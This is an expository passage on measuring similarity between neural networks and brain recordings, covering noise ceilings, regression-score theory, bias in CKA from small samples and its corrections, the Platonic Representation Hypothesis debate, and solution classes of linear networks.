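A brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, and no model of the stimulus can predict that variation. This limits the score that even a perfect model could reach, and the limit is called the noise ceiling.

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling by treating each recorded response as a signal, which depends on the stimulus, plus independent noise. Reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same stimuli. Only the signal is common to both, so reliability equals the signal's share of the variance. The ceiling is the correlation between a model that predicts the signal exactly and one noisy measurement, and it equals the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7, and a raw correlation of 0.42 is corrected to 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance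 explained, which is 0.18 before the correction and 0.36 after it.

Researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting the repeats of each stimulus into two halves and correlating the average responses. Each half has fewer repeats than the full dataset, so its average is noisier. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation r between halves into 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.325 becomes a reliability of 0.49. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) applies this correction to recordings from the second visual area.

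Definitions of the ceiling vary. Elmoznino and Bonner describe dividing the raw correlation by the split-half reliability itself, rather than by its square root, and then squaring the result. With a raw correlation of 0.42 and a reliability of 0.49, this gives 0.73, while the square-root method gives 0.36. Readers comparing corrected scores across papers should first check which definition each paper uses.

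### Prediction runs one way

Suppose a network tracks three unrelated properties of the stimuli with equal strength, and a brain area tracks only the first. The network's activity predicts the brain area's activity perfectly, but the brain area's activity explains only a third of the variance in the network's.

xcorr defends this asymmetry. A large language model represents many languages and file formats that most people have never learned, so a brain could resemble part of the model without the model as a whole resembling the brain. That is reasonable if the claim is only that the network contains what the brain area contains. It is a problem for the stronger claim that the two represent the same things. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested the stronger claim by also predicting network units from macaque IT. They found that mappings between two monkeys were symmetric,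 while those between networks and monkeys were not. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.3.

### What a linear map can hide

A regression can amplify a direction that is barely present in the network, ignore the directions that dominate it, and add up small contributions from thousands of units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the worry that this makes linear maps too flexible to distinguish the brain's mechanism from the alternatives.

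One check is to limit how many units the regression may use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) did this with sparse regression and plotted the score against the number of units. For the second visual area, the networks differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed to the score. Adding more units improved every network's score at about the same rate. Ordinary regression would make it hard to distinguish a network with a few units that closely resemble the neurons from one that needs many units to predict the neurons' activity.

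Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. They analyzed early and intermediate visual areas in scans of eight people who had repeatedly viewed the same 515 photographs. For each area, they split the repeats in half, predicted one half from the other, and identified the directions in the brain's responses that they could recover consistently over many such splits. Three directions carried 89% of the total weight on average. They then measured how much of each direction lay within the patterns that a network could predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

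The team ran this test on four vision architectures, each in a trained version and an untrained one with random weights. In 29 comparisons, the two versions' accuracies were within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, the gap between the two versions in coverage of the reproducible directions was larger than the gap for 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains, and in 21 of those 23 the trained network covered more. The untrained networks in these comparisons came from a single random seed, but a separate analysis that averaged over four seeds also found a clear advantage for training.

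An untrained network can sometimes match a trained one in prediction accuracy, which is a problem for treating accuracy as a measure of similarity. Encouragingly, the researchers could distinguish the two with the same data and the same kind of regression once they looked beyond average accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues treat good coverage as evidence about one brain area, one dataset and one kind of readout, not as proof that the whole network is brain-like.

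A score can also change while the network's behavior stays the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) adjusted the weights of the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard without changing its function. The network's score for IT ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a difference about as large as switching architectures might produce. Part of that range came from tailoring the weights to particular recording sites and images. On sites and images not used in the adjustment, the range was 0.039.

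Conversely, the regression may succeed for reasons unrelated to the function of interest. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that a good part of the score on the standard IT dataset came from the image backgrounds, although researchers use the dataset to study object recognition. Cueva (2024) optimized artificial data to resemble recordings from five monkey experiments. Linear regression and CKA could give high scores to data that failed to encode the variables the monkeys needed for their task, while good scores were harder to reach with Procrustes distance.

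### A theory of the prediction error

In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) worked out what a regression score depends on. Their theory starts from the network's similarity matrix YYᵀ, because ridge predictions depend on the network only through this matrix. Each eigenvector vᵢ of the matrix lists the positions of the stimuli along the network's i-th principal direction, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The eigenvalue λᵢ divided by M is the network's variance along that direction.

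The theory needs one fact about the brain, which is how its variance is divided among the network's directions:

Wᵢ = ‖Xᵀvᵢ‖² / ‖X‖²

These alignment coefficients sum to 1. If W₁ is 0.3, then 30% of the neural variance lies along the network's strongest direction. The prediction error E is the summed squared difference between predicted and recorded responses, divided by ‖X‖². It is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a model that always predicts zero. With p training stimuli, its expected value is

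E(p) = W₁E₁(p) + W₂E₂(p) + …, where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

Two further equations, each with a sum over all directions, fix the constants:

κ = α + κ Σ λᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ)

γ = Σ pλᵢ²/(pλᵢ + κ)²

Because κ is on both sides of its own equation, one has to solve for it numerically.

The formula is easier to read in terms of the fraction of each direction that the regression has learned, Lᵢ = pλᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ). The error along a direction is then (1 − Lᵢ)²/(1 − γ), where γ is the sum of the squared fractions divided by p. The constant κ works like a penalty. Even if the researcher sets α to zero, κ stays above zero as long as the network has more directions than there are training stimuli. In that case the equation for κ reduces to L₁ + L₂ + … = p. With 20 training stimuli, for example, the learned fractions add up to 20, and the directions with the largest eigenvalues have the largest fractions.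 Dividing by 1 − γ raises every error, because a regression with too few examples confuses some directions with others.

Suppose a network has 120 directions, ten with a variance of 81 and 110 with a variance of 1. A researcher trains on 20 stimuli from a much larger set, with α = 0. Solving the equations gives κ = 180, so the regression learns 90% of each strong direction and 10% of each weak one. Those fractions add up to 9 + 11 = 20, the number of training stimuli. The constant γ is 0.46, and the error is 0.01/0.54 = 0.02 along a strong direction and 0.81/0.54 = 1.5 along a weak one. If all the neural variance lies along the strong directions, the network predicts the brain almost perfectly. If it all lies along the weak ones, the network does worse than a model that always predicts zero. The eigenspectrum and the participation ratio (about 13) are the same in both cases, so the eigenspectrum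 alone can't determine the score.

To summarize where the error comes from, Canatar and colleagues write eᵢ for the product WᵢEᵢ and define an error radius R and an error dimension D:

R = √(e₁² + e₂² + …)

D = (e₁ + e₂ + …)² / (e₁² + e₂² + …)

The total error is R√D, where D, the error dimension, is the participation ratio applied to errors instead of variances. An error of 0.4 along a single direction has R = 0.4 and D = 1. The same error spread evenly over 100 directions has R = 0.04 and D = 100. An ordinary score can't distinguish the first case, where the network is missing one thing that the brain represents, from the second, where it is slightly wrong about a hundred things.

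The team tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 vision networks. The recordings from the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, covered 135 images of textures, and those from V4 and IT covered 3,200 images of objects. The team fitted the regressions on 60% of the stimuli with an α of almost zero. The theory accounted for 97% of the variation in measured error across layers for V4 and IT, and 90% for V1 and V2. It matched the measured error less well when they trained on a larger share of the stimuli, because it depends on good estimates of the small eigenvalues, which a finite set of stimuli tends to underestimate. The theory also treats brain responses as free of noise.

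Layers with similar errors had different combinations of R and D. For example, one comparison was between the standard version of ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, and a version trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. The two predicted V2, V4 and IT about equally well, but the resistant version's errors were concentrated in fewer directions. Canatar and colleagues had expected more variety across networks, which occupied a limited region of the possible combinations. The researchers don't know whether that reflects the networks' architectures or a constraint in the mathematics.

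The theory can also help explain why one network predicts better than another, by computing the error that would result from combining the eigenvalues of one with the alignment coefficients of the other. Canatar and colleagues did this with a trained and an untrained ResNet-50. The untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster, which means its variance was concentrated in fewer directions. For IT, however, switching the eigenvalues hardly changed the error, while switching the alignment coefficients did. Training had therefore improved the predictions mainly by aligning the network's directions with the ones that matter in IT.

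Eigenvalues mattered more in V1. When the team paired eigenvalues from early or late layers with alignment coefficients from early or late layers, the early-layer eigenvalues gave lower errors with both sets of coefficients. A network's eigenvalues also depend on the stimuli. The eigenvalues of early layers fell off more slowly than those of late layers for textures, but faster for pictures of objects.

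### Does high dimensionality explain good predictions?

Elmoznino and Bonner found that convolutional network layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict IT activity better. Many researchers had assumed instead that good vision systems compress images into a few useful dimensions. They used 10,000 photographs to compute the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensionality, for 568 layers from 46 networks, and compared it with how well each layer predicted recordings from 168 IT sites. The relationship held among trained and untrained networks separately, and when they compared the same layer across networks, which keeps depth and the number of units constant. It also appeared in human brain scans and with RSA, which fits no weights. It was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

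Overfitting can't explain this result, since the scores come from images that weren't used for fitting. The raw number of units doesn't seem to be responsible either. An earlier study from the Brain-Score project, *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), reduced every layer to 1,000 components and found no significant correlation between the original number of units and the score for IT, and only a modest one for V4.

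Elmoznino and Bonner explain the pattern with simulations. A network with hundreds of dimensions is more likely than a network with one to include dimensions that predict brain activity. They conclude that the richness of a network's features may explain its success better than its training task does. They also acknowledge that the simulations predict an advantage for high-dimensional networks even if the brain is low-dimensional, so the finding is little evidence about the dimensionality of cortex.

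The same pattern can be read as a reason to distrust the scores. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn to track their position from their own movements. Researchers had presented such networks as an explanation of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues found that the networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like activity unless researchers built it in by other means. Yet some published models of this kind reportedly predicted activity in the relevant part of the mouse brain almost as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer suggested that deep networks may give the regression more dimensions and "thus trivially achieve higher correlation scores".

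*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, a 2024 opinion piece by Schaeffer and colleagues, criticizes the whole approach. It argues that researchers never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain, used predictive accuracy as a stand-in, and then optimized it until the results mostly reflected general properties of linear regression. Schaeffer and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

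We can use the formula of Canatar and colleagues to judge how much of this is right. If the variance of the 120-direction network is spread evenly, its dimensionality is as high as possible. With 20 training stimuli, the regression then learns a sixth of every direction, and the error is 0.83 wherever the neural variance lies. That is far worse than the 0.02 of the uneven network with good alignment, but better than the 1.5 of the one with bad alignment. High dimensionality therefore protects against bad alignment, but it can't produce a good score by itself when data are scarce. With 100 training stimuli, the error of the evenly spread network falls to 0.17, still without any special alignment. So "trivially" is too strong in general, but it is nearly right when a network's features are broad enough to contain the neural responses and there are plenty of stimuli to fit them with.

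Whether real networks behave like this is disputed. Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four visual areas. Much of their disagreement with Elmoznino and Bonner comes from one preprocessing step. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature detector's activity over all image positions before computing dimensionality, while Canatar and colleagues used every activation. When Canatar and colleagues also averaged, they reproduced the relationship in IT. But regressions on the averaged activations generally predicted brain activity less well, so the averaging had removed useful information.

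Elmoznino and Bonner defend the averaging because they wanted to count the kinds of features a network has, regardless of where in the image they appear. In their data the relationship held without averaging, though it was weaker. They also warn against comparing dimensionality across very different architectures, because design choices such as the type of normalization can reshape the eigenspectrum without changing what the network has learned. They raise this objection to a survey by Conwell and colleagues that found no correlation among diverse trained networks, and it applies equally to the 32 networks of Canatar and colleagues, which included transformers as well as convolutional networks. The two results are compatible if dimensionality matters among similar networks but is outweighed by other differences among dissimilar ones. Dimensionality would then be useful for choosing between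 two versions of ResNet-50, but it would not explain well why networks in general predict the brain.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) gives Schaeffer's worry some support from a different kind of data. It simulated human judgments from known networks, then tried to identify the network behind each set of judgments by fitting a flexible linear map to every candidate. This identified the right network less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. The errors were related to how the fitted map distorted each candidate's geometry and to the effective dimensionality of the mapped features.

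## How small samples of neurons and stimuli distort the scores

Researchers usually want to compare whole systems, such as all the neurons in a brain area responding to all the images an animal might see. They have to estimate the similarity from the neurons they recorded and the images they showed. With few stimuli, CKA makes unrelated systems look alike. The standard correction fixes this, but with few neurons the corrected score makes similar systems look different.

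### How unrelated systems can score 0.91

Suppose X and Y each have N units, and every response is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The systems have nothing in common. Linear CKA compares their similarity matrices, K_X and K_Y. A diagonal entry of K_X compares a stimulus with itself. It is a sum of N squares, so it is close to N. An entry off the diagonal compares two different stimuli. It is a sum of N products with random signs, which mostly cancel, and its square averages N. Leaving aside the small effect of centering,

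‖K_X‖² ≈ M × N² + M(M − 1) × N ≈ MN(M + N)

and K_Y has the same size. When CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the products off the diagonal average out to zero, but the M products on the diagonal are about N² each. Therefore

CKA ≈ MN² / [MN(M + N)] = N / (M + N)

With 1,000 units and 100 stimuli, the diagonal entries are about 1,000 and the others are typically about 32, so the diagonal dominates both tables. CKA is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. With 10,000 stimuli, the same two systems would score 0.09. If the systems have different numbers of units, N_X and N_Y, the chance score for M stimuli is 1/√[(1 + M/N_X)(1 + M/N_Y)].

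Real responses vary more in some directions than in others, so the participation ratio roughly takes the place of N. The layer of 4,096 units with a 1/i spectrum, described earlier, has a participation ratio of 48. With 100 stimuli, two unrelated layers like this would score about 48/148, or 0.32, whereas using the unit count would give 0.98. The chance level therefore differs between layers of the same width, and a researcher can't calculate it from the size of the response matrix alone.

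Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters for brain data. They first compared a matrix of random numbers, with 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units, with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. The formula predicts that CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.7 as the number of units in the second matrix grows, and their scores did rise.

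They then compared the layers of two vision networks with public recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. The recordings included brain scans for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, for 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images, and separately replaced them with random numbers. The random numbers got high scores against both networks. The real brain scans scored only slightly higher than the shuffled ones, and for MEG there was no difference. Without the controls, a researcher could easily have concluded that the networks resembled both kinds of recording.

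This bias can also create false differences between brain regions. One participant had 839 voxels in V1 and 60 in the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. If these voxels contained only independent noise, the formula would give scores of about 0.73 for V1 and 0.28 for the face area when each was compared with a very wide network layer.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA responds partly to a general structure that all neural data share, since shuffled recordings and random numbers got different scores. A simpler explanation is that their eigenspectra differ. Shuffling the rows of a matrix doesn't change its participation ratio, so shuffled recordings keep the chance level of the original data. Random numbers spread their variance evenly, so their chance level is higher.

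### Leaving out self-comparisons

The bias comes from the diagonal, where each stimulus meets itself, so the usual remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Set the diagonals of K_X and K_Y to zero. Let A be the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, B the sum over stimuli of the product of their row totals, and T_X and T_Y their grand totals. The corrected overlap is

S(X, Y) = [A − 2B/(M − 2) + T_X T_Y/((M − 1)(M − 2))] / [M(M − 3)]

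The terms with B and the grand totals do the centering without using any stimulus twice in the same product. Debiased CKA is S(X, Y) / √[S(X, X) S(Y, Y)]. It averages about zero for unrelated systems and can be slightly negative in a particular sample.

With this version, Murphy and colleagues got scores of about zero for random and shuffled data. Scores for the brain scans were still positive but small, and the MEG recordings showed no detectable similarity to either network. Early visual areas now matched early network layers best, and later areas matched later layers. Other researchers had reported this pattern, but the uncorrected scores had hidden it. Cleaner recordings or more data might still reveal some similarity for MEG, so the team doesn't take that result as proof that there is none.

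### Too few neurons

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed that debiased CKA scores are too low because the measure still pairs each neuron with itself, even though it no longer compares a stimulus with itself. Each entry of K_X is a sum over neurons, so its square is a sum over pairs of neurons. N_X of these pairs match a neuron with itself, and their terms are squares, which can't be negative. These terms inflate S(X, X) and S(Y, Y) in the denominator. The numerator compares two systems with no neurons in common, so it has no such terms and stays correct, and dividing it by the inflated denominator lowers the score.

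Write γ_X and γ_Y for the participation ratios of the full populations. If all neurons have the same variance and there are enough data for the three overlaps to be stable, the expected score is approximately

true CKA / √[(1 + (γ_X − 1)/N_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/N_Y)]

Suppose a researcher takes two separate samples of 200 neurons from one population, whose responses vary equally along 300 directions. The true CKA is 1, but the expected score is 0.40. With 20 neurons in each sample, it is 0.06. If the responses varied along only 10 directions, the expected score with 20 neurons per sample would be 0.69. Showing more images doesn't raise the expected score, because the formula doesn't include the number of images, M.

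The random-matrix test that Murphy and colleagues used could not have exposed this problem, because the true CKA in that test is zero and any fraction of zero is zero.

Chun and colleagues extended the correction to exclude terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it on the large macaque dataset of Papale and colleagues. First, they split the electrodes in one brain area into two random sets. Both sets sample the same population, so the score should be 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. They then compared the two monkeys and found a corrected CKA of about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT.

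These numbers changed how the team interpreted the comparison with vision networks. Relative to the similarity between the two monkeys, the networks did about equally well in V1, V4 and IT. The best network layers had a lower CKA with IT than with V1, but the CKA between the monkeys was also lower in IT, by a similar factor. The older estimators could not have shown this reliably, because their scores for V4 and IT were still changing with the number of electrodes when the team used every electrode available.

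In another analysis, the team used CKA within a single brain area to test whether two categories of object evoke differently organized activity. A low score would indicate that the area separates the categories. The older estimator gave low scores in V1, the first stage of visual cortex, which suggested that V1 already distinguishes categories of object. The corrected scores were close to 1, so the apparent distinction came from the estimator's bias.

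The shrinkage does less harm when researchers rank several networks against one set of brain recordings. If they measure every unit in each network, only the factor for the brain remains in the formula. That factor is the same for all the networks, so on average their CKA scores fall by the same proportion and keep their order.

Other scores can rank models differently when few neurons are sampled. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains the loss in terms of principal directions. With few neurons, each measured direction is a blend of several true ones. The strongest directions survive fairly well, but those with variance below a threshold that depends on M/N mix almost completely with the rest. In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 sampled neurons, one model shared the brain's three strongest directions, while another shared the next three and was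 more similar to the brain overall. Singular vector CCA with ten components scored the second model higher on the whole population, but the first higher on the sample.

The same paper tries to undo the blending. It assumes that the population's variances follow a power law, estimates how fast they fall, and infers the most plausible overlap between the true directions. For two identical simulated populations, this method recovered a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. With 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in the second visual area, it consistently gave higher similarities than the raw scores. But nobody knows the true similarity for those recordings, and the estimate depends on the assumed power law. That assumption calls for caution because the later eigenvalues in mouse visual cortex are disputed.

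Small samples can also make systems differ in reality, and then no correction should remove the difference. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* concerns the data that networks learn from. The researchers trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy datasets that followed the same underlying rule, then checked whether stimuli that were neighbors in one network were neighbors in the other. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. Let s be the ratio of signal to noise and a the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. When a is greater than 1, the correlation is

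s / [s + 1/(a − 1)]

With equal signal and noise (s = 1), the correlation is 0.5 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, and it falls to zero as the two numbers become equal. At that point, the network can only just fit every noisy example. With half as many examples as dimensions, a companion formula gives 0.17. The correlation therefore falls and then rises as the training set grows. The researchers found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and on real images. The networks that made the fewest errors on new data were not always the most alike.

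### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Even after correcting all three overlaps, CKA keeps a small bias, because it divides one noisy estimate by the square root of two others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator can remove this bias completely, and that the same is true of the squared Procrustes distance. They study a quantity that uses the same overlaps without dividing:

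CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

The centered kernel distance (CKD) is the ordinary distance between two systems' centered similarity matrices, each divided by that system's number of units. Harvey and colleagues had already studied it as the average difference between the systems' linear readouts. The estimate leaves out every product that pairs a stimulus with itself, and its first two terms also leave out products that pair a neuron with itself. This makes each term, and therefore their sum, correct on average.

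An unbiased estimate can still vary widely from sample to sample, so the team also derived a limit on its variance. With ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y,

variance of the CKD² estimate ≤ C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme individual responses can be. If the systems differ clearly, the typical error shrinks in proportion to √ε as the samples grow. If they are nearly identical, the first term almost vanishes and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to ε.

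The number of properties in which the stimuli vary does not appear in this rate, even though many statistical problems need far more data as this number grows. One example is estimating how a single neuron responds across all possible stimuli. Under standard assumptions about how smoothly the response changes, halving the expected squared error takes 64 times as many stimuli when they vary in 10 properties, and 2,048 times as many when they vary in 20. CKD avoids this problem because it is only an average over pairs of stimuli. Similarly, a poll's margin of error depends on how many people answer, not on how many ways people can differ.

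However, the guarantee applies to the absolute error. When a population spreads its variance over more directions, the similarities between different stimuli get smaller, and so do the distances between systems. The same absolute error can then be a larger share of the distance, so high-dimensional representations may still need more data for a precise relative comparison.

Because of the variance limit, Xiong and colleagues recommend using roughly as many stimuli as neurons, unless one of them is much easier to add. For example, with 100 stimuli and 100 neurons from each of two animals, ε is 0.03. Increasing the number of stimuli to 10,000 reduces ε to 0.0201. Keeping the original 100 stimuli and doubling the neurons to 200 per animal reduces it slightly more, to 0.02.

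Many existing datasets are far from this balance. In the macaque recordings with 25,000 images, one study kept 117 reliable IT sites in one monkey and 141 in the other. Comparing these two monkeys gives an ε of 0.0157, and keeping only 1,000 of the images would raise it to 0.0166. The other 24,000 images may help in fitting a regression, but they make this distance little more precise.

The team tested the theory on random networks, trained vision networks and the macaque recordings, and the errors followed the predicted pattern. They also compared ten systems (three visual areas in each of two monkeys, plus four networks) and ranked the pairs by distance. Balanced samples recovered the correct order about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as many stimuli or ten times as many neurons, but not both.

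Experimenters must also decide how often to repeat each stimulus, since every repeat takes time that could be used to show a new one. If the noise in different neurons is independent, one presentation is enough for an unbiased estimate. Often the noise is shared, because a change in the animal's alertness, for example, can affect many neurons at once. Two neurons can then appear to respond similarly to a stimulus only because both were more active on that trial. With two presentations, the estimator can multiply responses from different trials, and the shared noise averages out. Xiong and colleagues show that two presentations are necessary and sufficient in this case. In many large datasets, most images were shown only once, and the resulting bias may be small if the noise is nearly independent.

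CKD's one serious drawback is that it depends on the scale of the responses. If Y is the same as X except that every response is twice as large, each entry of its similarity matrix is four times as large. CKA is still 1, but CKD is three times the size of X's own matrix. This is a problem for comparing brains with networks, because one system's responses may be spike counts and the other's may be in arbitrary units. Rescaling the responses first would solve it, but that means dividing by an estimated size, which brings back the kind of bias CKD was meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues leave this unresolved and do not argue that CKD should replace other measures.

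### Are AI models converging?

These biases are central to a dispute about *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which reported that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. The paper proposed that this happens because all the models are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth can each raise a score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-caption pairs. It compared language models from three families with vision models from five, giving 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of stimuli ranged from 0.19 to 8. For random responses spread evenly over all units, the chance CKA would be 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

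Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers rarely know which layers to compare. They usually try every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which tends to rise with the number of tries even when the scores are random. For independent scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Neighboring layers have similar activity, so the effective number of tries is smaller than the number of layer pairs, but deeper models still have an advantage. The same inflation can affect brain comparisons that report each network's best layer, unless the researchers choose the layer using separate data.

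Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation null. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, applying the same shuffle to every layer of the model, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores the two models get when nothing links their stimuli. The threshold t is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

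(observed score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the observed score is below t

With a threshold of 0.5, an observed CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 after correction, while a perfect score stays at 1. Repeating the search for the best pair of layers within each shuffle is essential, because correcting each pair separately and then taking the best still produced inflated scores on random data.

The method works for any similarity measure, and for CKA its results closely match those of the debiased formula. It assumes that every pairing of stimuli would be equally likely if the systems were unrelated. This assumption fails for groups of related stimuli, such as frames from the same film, so they require a more restricted shuffle. The method only adjusts the scores so that zero is the level expected for unrelated systems. It can't recover similarity that was missed because few neurons were sampled, and Xiong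 and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer an unbiased estimate.

Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The share of mutual nearest neighbors kept a correlation of about 0.85, and its chance level stays at about 0.01 however wide the models are. A version of CKA that depends mainly on very short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which stimuli are neighbors but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighborhoods.

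A correlation of 0.45 is above zero, and part of the drop may come from the correction. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the best observed score and the highest chance score can come from different layers. Suppose a small model has one informative layer, with an observed CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3. Its calibrated score is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. In a larger model, the same layer has an observed score of 0.55 and the same threshold, but another layer with no real similarity has a threshold of 0.5. Searching over both layers raises the threshold to 0.5 or slightly higher, so the calibrated score is at most 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The larger model therefore appears less similar, even though its informative layer has a higher observed score.

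Something like this seems to have happened with the LLaMA family of language models. The correlation between model size and the maximum CKA over layers was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the model or at its end, the trend kept its sign after calibration. So the reanalysis shows that the original CKA trend was inflated, but it doesn't establish that the models' overall geometry has stopped converging.

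*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* questions whether the remaining agreement is only local. For each model, it connects all the stimuli in a tree with the smallest total link length, then counts the links that two models share. After the same permutation correction, this overlap also rose with capability. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree. The paper concludes that models converge on which stimuli are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

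The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it appears, because the test mostly repeats a comparison of nearest neighbors. Any such tree must include the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbor, and *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but had no established trend with model size.

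Neighbor agreement also depends on the number of stimuli. In a set of 1,024, ten neighbors are the nearest 1%, which can include quite different pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the number of neighbors at ten and enlarged the set to 15 million. Agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so large sets do not always eliminate agreement. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% at every size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The correlation of 0.85 therefore applies to broad neighborhoods and is weak evidence that the models organize fine distinctions in the same way.

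Longer captions didn't close this gap. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from a standard image collection, but agreement with the vision model stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between vision and language had reached 83–92% of its level between vision models, while RSA, which gives more weight to the full ordering of distances, had reached only 51–58%. Newer language models that did better on reasoning tests showed no matching rise in neighbor agreement, although the earlier trend continued in part when the researchers measured capability by how well a model predicts text.

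## Mathematical results on whether the same function implies the same representation

Similarity scores are useful evidence about function only if systems that do the same thing tend to have similar representations. Theorists can check this exactly in small linear networks, where they can write down every set of weights that solves a task.

In a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, the first layer, A, turns the stimuli U into hidden responses X = UA, and the second layer, B, turns those into outputs XB. Replacing A with AQ and B with Q⁻¹B, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the outputs unchanged, because UAQQ⁻¹B = UAB. But the hidden responses become XQ, so the similarity matrix XXᵀ becomes XQQᵀXᵀ. Only rotations and reflections preserve the similarity matrix for every set of responses.

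The square and the rectangle from the four-point example are such a pair. Tripling the first unit's responses turns the square into the rectangle, and dividing that unit's outgoing weights by three restores the output. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet the linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.78. Rescaling a unit does not affect CCA, but the hidden layers of networks that solve the same task can differ in other ways too.

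### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of optimal weights for a two-layer linear network. The hidden layer can respond to features of the stimuli that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer gives these responses no weight or cancels them out, so invertible changes don't produce all the solutions. Input directions that never appear in the training data can also have any weights.

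The optimal weights fall into four classes, depending on which quantities are minimized to narrow the choice. "Size" here means the sum of squared entries.

| Class | What the weights minimize, besides training error | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map AB | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden responses plus size of B | Fixed by the outputs |
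| Minimum weight norm | Size of A plus size of B | Fixed by the inputs and outputs |

Braun and colleagues call the representations in the first two classes task-agnostic and those in the last two task-specific. They illustrate the difference with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable). They found optimal weights for which the hidden responses, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm class, the matrix reflected the hierarchy, and closely related items had similar responses.

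It is easy to see why that class has only one similarity matrix. Along each direction, the strength f of the output is the hidden strength a times the readout weight b. Of all the pairs with ab = f, the one with the smallest a² + b² has a = b = √f. If F is the matrix of outputs, the hidden similarity matrix is therefore the square root of the outputs' similarity matrix:

XXᵀ = (FFᵀ)^½

For example, if the outputs form a rectangle nine times as wide as it is high, the hidden responses form a rectangle three times as wide as it is high. Conversely, squaring the hidden similarity matrix gives the output similarity matrix, so two networks in this class with the same hidden matrix must produce outputs with the same geometry.

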